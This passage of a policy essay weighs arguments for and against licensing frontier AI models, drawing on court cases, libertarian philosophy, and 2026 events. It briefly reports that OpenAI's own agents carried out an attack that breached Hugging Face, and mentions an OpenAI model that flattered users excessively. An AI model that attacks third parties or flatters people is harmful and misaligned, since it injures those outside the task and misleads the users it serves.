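The closest precedent for the events of June also concerned an export licence. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence to publish it. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed and objected that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and had no firm deadlines. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling.

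*Bernstein* is therefore not binding, and its reasoning may not cover AI models. The judges protected source code because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. They did not extend that protection to object code, which only machines read. Mark and Scher argue that training algorithms resemble source code but that weights resemble object code, because people don't discuss a trillion numbers individually. The distinction seems reasonable, though researchers publish weights so that others can study them.

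Later courts have often accepted that code is speech but still upheld regulations on it. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for copying DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The government would probably use the same reasoning to defend a licensing requirement for frontier models.

Opponents of licensing can cite a newer case, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The majority said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expression, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of views. By the same logic, a developer that deliberately trains its model to answer in a certain way has a good argument against officials who demand a different political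 tone. But the majority did not decide whether this protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

TikTok relied on the decision when it challenged a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. According to the Civitas Institute, TikTok's main argument was that its recommendation algorithm was protected speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the law affected speech and upheld it unanimously, largely because China could have collected data on 170 million Americans. A court can therefore uphold a law on national security grounds even if it takes the speech claim seriously.

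Courts have said very little about model output. In the Florida lawsuit against Character Technologies, the judge declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, writing that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) should qualify. TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) that the ruling is contrary to law and logic. It warns that if model output is not protected as speech, the government could restrict and even dictate what models produce.

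The law professor Salib (2024) takes the opposite view. He argues that a video game expresses its designers' message, but developers build chatbots to say almost anything, including things that neither the developer nor the user has thought of. He compares a chatbot to a child, whose words are not her parents' speech. In his view, speech is protected only if it has a protected speaker. He accepts that the First Amendment would still apply, though less strictly, because rules on tools for speaking can burden the people who use them.

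Mark and Scher take a more moderate position, which seems the most likely to prevail. They expect courts to protect people who use a model to express themselves, without giving the model any rights of its own. They also stress the rights of listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda, although the rule mainly restricted material sent by foreign governments. A reader could similarly claim a right to receive a model's answers.

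A Colorado case could test some of this. In April, xAI challenged the state's AI law, arguing that it would silence speech that conflicts with the state's viewpoint, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato Expert* (2026). The case concerns a state's influence over a model's content, so even a clear victory for xAI would not settle whether a federal agency may test models for their ability to help with cyberattacks.

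The First Amendment is therefore likely to be strongest against the abuse Cato fears most, an official who makes approval depend on a model's politics, and much weaker against a narrow licence with deadlines and access to a judge. But a constitutional right only helps a company willing to sue, and a developer that expects to need approval again next year may prefer to give way, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6.

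### Montana's right to compute

Some free-market groups want statutes that protect AI more directly than the First Amendment does. Montana passed the first, the Right to Compute Act, in April 2025. It treats the private ownership and use of computing resources as part of the rights to property and free expression. Under the act, state and local governments may restrict lawful computing only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

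Montana's act reverses the usual burden of proof, as Thierer recommends. Courts normally uphold an economic regulation if the legislature had any rational basis for it, but Montana would have to produce evidence for a rule that limited training runs. Montana's legislature still accepted some safety rules, since the act requires a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure.

A frontier licence might survive the Montana test, since preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but the state would have to show why testing without a veto would not be enough. A duty to publish a safety report might not count as a restriction on computing.

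The act has little practical effect on frontier models. It does not bind the federal government, so it could not have stopped the Commerce Department in June. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or exempt a new licensing law from it. Supporters could get stronger protection by amending the state constitution, but federal law would still override the amendment.

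## How much of the opposition comes from distrust of the state

Most arguments against licensing, like Montana's law, favour people who want to build something over officials who want to stop them. Some opponents believe they have a right to build what they like. Others expect officials to misuse any power they get, or think AI isn't dangerous enough to need special control. Opponents often give all these reasons together, but different evidence bears on each. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but not that an agency would handle the danger well, and neither finding could refute a claim about rights.

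### What libertarian rights allow

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state, one that does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud. Nozick, an American philosopher, thought that people have rights before any government exists and that these rights limit what governments may do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*). He pictured a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent.

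A punch clearly crosses the boundary, but a risk of harm is harder to judge. Nozick asks why people shouldn't be free to cross boundaries as long as they pay for the damage. One of his answers is that people would live in fear. Suppose someone tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that he will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month in dread, and so would everyone else who knew that the law allowed this, but he would pay only the person he hurt. Nozick concludes that a society may ban acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be fully compensated. He adds that some injuries may be impossible to compensate.

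He doesn't want to ban every act that might cross a boundary, because mining and running trains also put strangers at risk. He looks for a cut-off but doesn't find one. One possibility is that a risky act violates someone's rights once the expected harm reaches a fixed amount. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so that amount could be no more than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is an expected harm of a penny. A year of driving probably exposes each of the driver's neighbours to more risk than that.

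Nozick sees three ways to treat a risky act:

- forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt
- allow it if the person compensates whoever gets hurt
- allow it if the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk

Compensating victims works only if the person who harmed them can pay. A society that banned every uninsured risk would not be very free, but Nozick also asks why some people should bear the burdens of other people's freedom. He proposes a principle of compensation, under which people who forbid someone to do something that only might harm them must make up for the disadvantage this causes him. For example, an epileptic who may not drive should get help with the cost of taxis, because almost everyone else drives.

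The principle has limits. Nozick says you owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you. He also says residents owe nothing to a nearby manufacturer they stop from using an efficient but very dangerous process, because the manufacturer can still earn a living in other ways.

A developer with a dangerous frontier model resembles the manufacturer more than the epileptic. Very few companies train frontier models, and one that had to withhold a model could usually sell others. No payment could make up for the harm to victims of an engineered epidemic. On Nozick's account, a government could therefore probably stop the release without compensating the developer.

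Nozick's argument gives less support to a licence that holds back every frontier model until officials have examined it, since many of those models would be harmless. He raises the same problem about a driver with epilepsy who might never hurt anyone, and asks why that driver should bear the full burden of our inability to identify him in advance. A short review at public expense might be fair, but a year's delay would be harder to defend. Nozick also never says how large a risk must be before a government may forbid it.

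Nozick needed this argument to justify having any state. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he had to show why a dominant protection agency could stop others from enforcing justice privately. He answered that private enforcement puts everyone nearby at great risk. Anyone who accepts his minimal state has already accepted one ban on a risky activity.

Stricter libertarians reject his approach. Murray Rothbard objected in 1977 that if people may use force against merely risky acts, there is almost no limit to what they can forbid. Rothbard's view would rule out an AI licence. Taken literally, it would also protect a drunk driver until he hit someone, although Rothbard expected the private owners of roads to set their own rules.

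Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reaches the opposite conclusion from libertarian premises in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* (2023). He argues that a company commits a kind of theft if it keeps the winnings from a gamble and leaves strangers with the losses. Ordinary insurance can't solve this when the possible loss is human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim. Soares would therefore make developers pay everyone in advance, which is Nozick's option of compensating everyone exposed to the risk. The table shows what this would cost if each of 8 billion people valued their life at $10 million:

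| Chance that the model kills everyone | Payment to each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $80 trillion |

A very large developer could perhaps afford the first payment, but nobody could afford the last. The scheme would also need an agreed estimate of the risk and a way to pay everyone on Earth, and some people would refuse at any price. Soares admits that the world can't run such a system, so he supports a government-enforced global halt to AI, which he calls a last resort.

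Libertarian rights alone therefore don't rule out controls on a catastrophic risk, unless one accepts Rothbard's version of them. An opponent of licensing also has to claim that the risk is small, that a licence would not reduce it, or that officials would do more damage with the power than the models would. Four comparisons help to show which of these claims matter most:

1. whether the same writers reject licences for drugs, aircraft and professions
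2. whether people who share their politics reach a different verdict on AI
3. whether people with different politics reach the same verdict
4. whether the opponents distrust government only when it gets in their way

### The same writers on drugs, aircraft and professions

Many opponents of AI licensing also oppose other permits, as one would expect if they distrusted the state in general. Friedman wanted to end the licensing of doctors. The economist Shirley Svorny recommended the same in a 2008 paper for the Cato Institute, which has also criticised the FDA's power over new drugs for decades. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that his taste for light regulation extends "far beyond AI". He would delete entire areas of law, and compares accumulated rules to forest brush that needs an occasional controlled burn.

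Reason (2023) made a similarly general case against AI licences, arguing that they favour large companies that can afford to deal with the bureaucracy. That objection could also apply to taxi licences, but the magazine raised another that was specific to AI, arguing that the regulator of a general-purpose technology could interfere in nearly every sector of the economy.

The pattern is weaker for aircraft. Free-market writers praise the airline deregulation of 1978, which left safety certificates in place, but they rarely campaign to abolish the certificates. Some, including Thierer and Friedman, accept that controls may be justified where many strangers could die.

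Castro opposes pre-approval for AI partly because he thinks models are unlike drugs. That argument doesn't depend on general distrust of the state, since he could think the FDA does an excellent job and still reject a similar agency for AI.

A writer's record on other permits affects how much a reader can learn from his verdict. Suppose a reader thinks a proposed AI licence is equally likely to do more good than harm or more harm than good. The table uses invented figures for two writers who both oppose it:

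| Writer | Chance of opposing a good licence | Chance of opposing a harmful licence | Chance that this licence is harmful, given the writer's opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes nearly every licence | 95% | 99% | 51% |
| Judges each case separately | 30% | 90% | 75% |

The first writer would have opposed a good licence too, so his opposition is almost no evidence that a particular licence is bad. His arguments may still be excellent, and the reader has to judge them separately.

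General distrust of the state may also be well founded. If agencies have often protected established companies or delayed useful products, that is evidence that an AI agency would do the same. This argument therefore depends more on the history of agencies such as the FDA than on what AI models can do.

### Libertarians who disagree about AI

People who distrust government disagree about frontier AI, so distrust alone doesn't determine their positions. Ball is hostile to regulation but supports audits of the largest developers, and Buterin would consider a worldwide pause on large-scale computing.

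Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees even more sharply with most libertarians. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he refers to "my fellow old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein. "Liberaltarian" combines "liberal" and "libertarian", so the phrase shows libertarian sympathies rather than strict libertarianism. He also says he learned as a child from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that all government rests on violence.

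Yudkowsky still applies a fairly libertarian rule to most products. If a product endangers only willing customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. If it endangers people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, he would let cities or countries try different laws. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, he wants an international treaty.

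He puts superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in the last category. His proposed treaty would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. If a country defied the treaty and diplomacy failed, he would accept an airstrike on its data centre. He acknowledges that this is force, but distinguishes it from other violence because people would know the rule in advance and could avoid it by obeying.

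His example shows that someone can regard government as violence and still want far more control over AI than any of the licensing proposals in Washington would impose. It doesn't support those proposals, because a national licence would not satisfy him, since a superintelligence built elsewhere could kill Americans just as easily.

Writing for Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan, also a libertarian, answered an earlier version of Yudkowsky's case. He thought it plausible that some AI systems would be dangerously "un-nice", but only because many governments would build them that way on purpose. He was no more afraid of such systems than of the un-nice governments that already exist. He added that, given the history of human error and passion in nuclear politics, a greater role for AI made him a little less worried.

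Caplan's distrust of government affects his view of the facts as well as of regulation, because he expects the danger to come from states. The breach of Hugging Face, which no government ordered, is evidence against that expectation. It was small compared with the disasters Yudkowsky fears, but Caplan's account hardly allows for it.

*Who is advocating for regulations?*, a discussion on LessWrong, suggests why warnings that regulation would concentrate power don't persuade libertarians like Yudkowsky. They already agree that concentrated power is often harmful, so the warnings don't change their minds unless the speaker also explains why it would be worse than the disaster they want to prevent. Their disagreement with Caplan is mostly about how likely that disaster is.

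### Critics of licensing who want more from government

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, start from the difficulty of enforcement rather than the think tanks' distrust of the state. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that criminals would ignore a licence requirement, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As training became cheaper, more people could afford it, and officials would need increasingly intrusive surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation to catch those without a licence. They thought licensing could gain a few years at most.

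Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They pointed out that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in 60 days, and estimated the cost at under $1 million. Even at full speed, those chips would have performed only about 6 × 10^23 operations in that time, less than a hundredth of California's threshold. The example shows that a licence could not cover all capable models, but it is little evidence against a licence that applied only to frontier models.

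They also cited a 44-fold fall in the cost of training an image classifier between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would still cost about $12 million in four years, which few criminals could pay. Training costs for language models may fall faster, but even "a few years" could be valuable if governments used them to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan also warned that licensing would leave the market to a few companies. If thousands of apps relied on the same model, attackers could exploit one flaw in all of them. A job applicant whom the model rejected once might be rejected everywhere. Those companies would also influence what people could say and hear.

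The claim that licensing would keep rivals out seems to conflict with the claim that nobody could enforce a licence. Both could still be true if start-ups obeyed the law and criminals didn't. Licensing would then reduce competition without stopping the people it was meant to stop.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected, in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", that AI would change society gradually over decades, as electricity did, giving people time to adapt. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026 after Anthropic withheld Mythos, argues that trying to keep a dangerous capability in a few hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences across society.

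The educational technologist Stephen Downes summarises Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to extraordinary intervention: it usually restricts activity because of harms that are expected but not yet seen, it limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal government. The first two would fit easily into a Cato paper, so Kapoor and Narayanan are not completely independent witnesses. But they want governments to invest heavily in resilience, which Cato would probably resist.

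Their own remedy also depends on competent government. They blame the lack of investment partly on "sclerosis in the federal government". Downes notes that the main objection to resilience is that it requires far more people to act than a plan to control a few companies would. If the federal government can't supervise five developers, it may also struggle to organise better defences in thousands of hospitals and power stations.

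*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects the premise that AI is a normal technology but says the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the United States must not slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. People can therefore reject strict controls on AI whether they expect it to be ordinary or extraordinary.

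Scholars who specialise in regulation also have doubts. Daniel Carpenter, known for his history of the FDA, does not reflexively oppose agencies. Yet in *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) conclude that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if legislators applied it simplistically. The product would be hard to define, and regulators would face dangers whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. But the paper's subtitle refers to the "plausibility" of approval as well as its pitfalls, so its conclusion is narrower than Cato's.

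Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* also finds licensing alone insufficient, especially if it applies only above a certain scale of capability, because it argues for broader oversight. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that a single AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict existing agencies. It recommends harmful-incident reporting and outside audits under government supervision.

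People with no general distrust of the state have therefore found serious practical problems with licensing, which strengthens the case against it. They give much less support to the view that existing law is enough, because most of them want new rules or more public spending.

### Preemption and public money

Someone who distrusts the state in general should distrust governments he likes as well as those he dislikes. Andreessen Horowitz doesn't have this general distrust, and has never really claimed to. In its 2025 roadmap, the firm asked for federal research money and a public institute to supply computing power.

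a16z also wants federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In *Who Regulates AI?*, a 2025 podcast discussion, the firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, defends this with an argument for limited government. He says the Constitution lists the powers of Congress, while the states have broader powers over conduct within their borders. On this view, states may punish harmful uses of AI, but rules on how developers build models belong to Congress, which has the power to regulate commerce between states.

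Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who drafted a three-year moratorium on state AI rules, says on the podcast that letting California redesign the engine of every car would cause nationwide chaos. But California has set its own emission rules for new cars since the 1960s, usually with federal permission. Other states copied those rules, and manufacturers changed their engines to comply. The changes were expensive, and Congress withdrew some of the permission in 2025, but California's rules did not break up the national market.

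The Supreme Court has also allowed states more freedom than the firm's argument suggests. In 2023 it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs that farmers confine too tightly, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Congress can override a state's AI law, but it is much less certain that states exceed their powers whenever their rules affect how companies elsewhere make a product.

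Frazier also concedes that the vast majority of the roughly 1,100 state AI bills in 2025 are narrow and address local concerns that states should handle. The total that opponents often quote is therefore a poor measure of how many states want to regulate model development.

Someone who distrusts government in general has good reasons to prefer fifty state governments to one federal government, since a state's mistake affects fewer people, other states can learn from it, and residents can leave. Frazier instead quotes James Iredell, a politician of the founding era, who called North Carolina's laws "the vilest collection of trash ever formed by a legislative body". If that is a reason to distrust state legislatures, it is not obvious why Congress would do better.

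The firm can reasonably reply that a large developer can't avoid California, New York and Illinois, so those states' laws effectively govern people elsewhere who never voted for them. Competition between states doesn't work well when companies can't leave. But preemption gives all the power to the federal government, which made the strongest intervention against AI companies in 2026 when it took Fable 5 off the market.

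The Cato Institute faces the same problem. It welcomed the Trump administration's 2026 proposal for a national AI framework, which would override burdensome state laws on AI development but keep general laws against fraud. It compared AI policy to a layer cake of chips, models and applications, with a different mix of state and federal power for each layer. This approach fits the constitutional division of powers, but it requires libertarians to trust federal officials more than state ones.

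Cato also criticized those officials. The framework asked Congress to stop the government from pressuring AI companies over content. Cato called this an "apparent hypocrisy", given the administration's fight with Anthropic and its use of federal agencies against private speech. Cato added that both parties have used agencies against speech they dislike.

The Cato Institute was harsher about a 291-page draft bill that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, had named after President Trump. Cato objected to the bill's duty of care for developers, private lawsuits, and outside audits for bias against conservatives. Such audits could let officials pressure companies to build models that suited the government's politics. Cato would probably have been gentler with a bill meant to protect conservatives if its distrust were partisan.

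Part of Cato's case rests on the claim that AI models behave unpredictably, so developers need to release them, learn from users and correct them. Its example is an OpenAI model that was too flattering until users complained and the company fixed it. That is a good example of learning by trial and error, but only because excessive flattery is easy to reverse.

Cato also makes some exceptions to its suspicion of government. It wants Congress to declare that training AI on copyrighted material is lawful, which other defenders of property rights might dispute, and it wants any retraining programme to include quick cash grants for displaced workers. These exceptions are small compared with Andreessen Horowitz's public institute, so Cato's distrust seems broad and fairly consistent, while the firm seems to distrust government mainly when it might slow technology down.

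### What each argument depends on

The table shows whether a person who thinks the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration do a good job would still accept each of the main arguments. If so, the argument doesn't depend on general distrust of the state.

| Argument against licensing | Needs general distrust? | Fact about AI it needs | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can't know enough to judge a new model | Partly | Dangers are too varied to test in advance | Tests before release reliably identify the models that later cause serious harm |
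| Officials will delay too much because nobody sees the victims of delay | Yes | Delay costs more than the harm it prevents | An agency approves safe models within weeks, year after year |
| Delay sacrifices enormous benefits | No | Large benefits are near, and extinction is extremely unlikely | Good evidence that a short delay greatly reduces a serious risk |
| The United States will lose to China | No | The American lead is small, and reviews would shrink it | The lead holds steady under a working system of reviews |
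| Large companies will use the rules to keep out rivals | Partly | Start-ups could otherwise reach the frontier | New developers keep entering after a licence takes effect |
| The law should punish misuse, not regulate development | No | Serious harm comes from users, after release | Serious harm comes from models that developers are still testing |
| Compute thresholds catch the wrong models | No | Training computation is a poor guide to danger | Dangerous abilities nearly always appear first above the threshold |
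| Existing law and lawsuits are enough | No, since it relies on courts | Developers can pay for the harm their models cause | A disaster costs far more than the developer is worth |
| Officials will use approval to control speech or punish critics | Yes | Models carry or shape a lot of speech | Courts quickly correct abuses under presidents of both parties |
| Nobody can enforce a licence | No | Many people will soon be able to train dangerous models | Only a few large companies can train them for many years |

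Most of the arguments depend more on claims about AI than on a general distrust of government, although that distrust may make them easier for supporters to believe. Someone who trusted every agency could still oppose licensing because of competition with China or because thresholds work badly.

The arguments about invisible victims and political abuse are the hardest to test. Opponents of licensing can dismiss one honest agency as a lucky exception, so proving them wrong would take many years and several administrations. Supporters are also hard to prove wrong, because they can blame every bad agency on poor design.

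The 2026 breach of Hugging Face counts against leaving development unregulated, and the suspension of Fable 5 the same year supports the warning about political abuse.

### After Mythos, Fable 5 and Hugging Face

The events of 2026 changed Cato's policy requests more than its beliefs. In May it relied mainly on voluntary testing, but after the June suspension Londoño asked for a statute that would limit regulators. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) also focused on the government's conduct. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* says the Commerce Department "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety protocols. It argues that companies' freedom to release models exists in name only, even though nobody has declared an emergency.

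AEI quotes the terms Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced when he lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to find and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of future models. The last commitment supports AEI's view that a single dispute can lead to a lasting system of supervision without a vote in Congress.

Andreessen Horowitz had already accepted federal testing in December 2025, and after the breach it continued to stress competition. Ball had argued for rules on catastrophic risk before the suspension and the breach, so these events support his position but did not lead him to it. Kapoor and Narayanan, who called licensing infeasible in 2023, softened slightly. In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute essay still called such measures less effective, but warned that policymakers who failed to invest in resilience might be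 forced to adopt them.

Supporters of regulation focused more on the models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) used the Hugging Face breach to argue for better information-sharing requirements, a much smaller step than a licence. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own agents were responsible. After Mythos, a commentary in Just Security went further, arguing that governments could license training runs above a compute threshold because a handful of firms make the necessary chips. It treats this chokepoint as an advantage, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan see relying on a chokepoint as a weakness. Both accept that such controls mainly buy time.

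When Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, he cited Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as models with insufficient guardrails, according to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Cato cites the suspension of the same models as an abuse of power. Both could be right, since a government can respond arbitrarily to a real danger.

Writers on each side also claim to know why their opponents deny what the writers consider obvious. Ball says libertarians have mostly responded to catastrophic risk by denying that it exists. Yudkowsky says opponents of regulation want any danger of extinction to imply something unacceptable, so that they can deny that the danger exists. Kapoor and Narayanan said in 2023 that lobbying for licences could be seen as regulatory capture.

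These are inferences about motives, and most rest on little more than the fact that a belief is convenient. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, asks for fewer state laws and cheaper computing for start-ups, but a firm would ask for both whether it wanted faster growth for everyone or higher returns for its investors. Its motives would be clearer if it supported a policy that helped growth but hurt its own portfolio, or the reverse. Caplan is unusual because he describes the link himself. He says he expects dangerous AI mainly from governments that want it.
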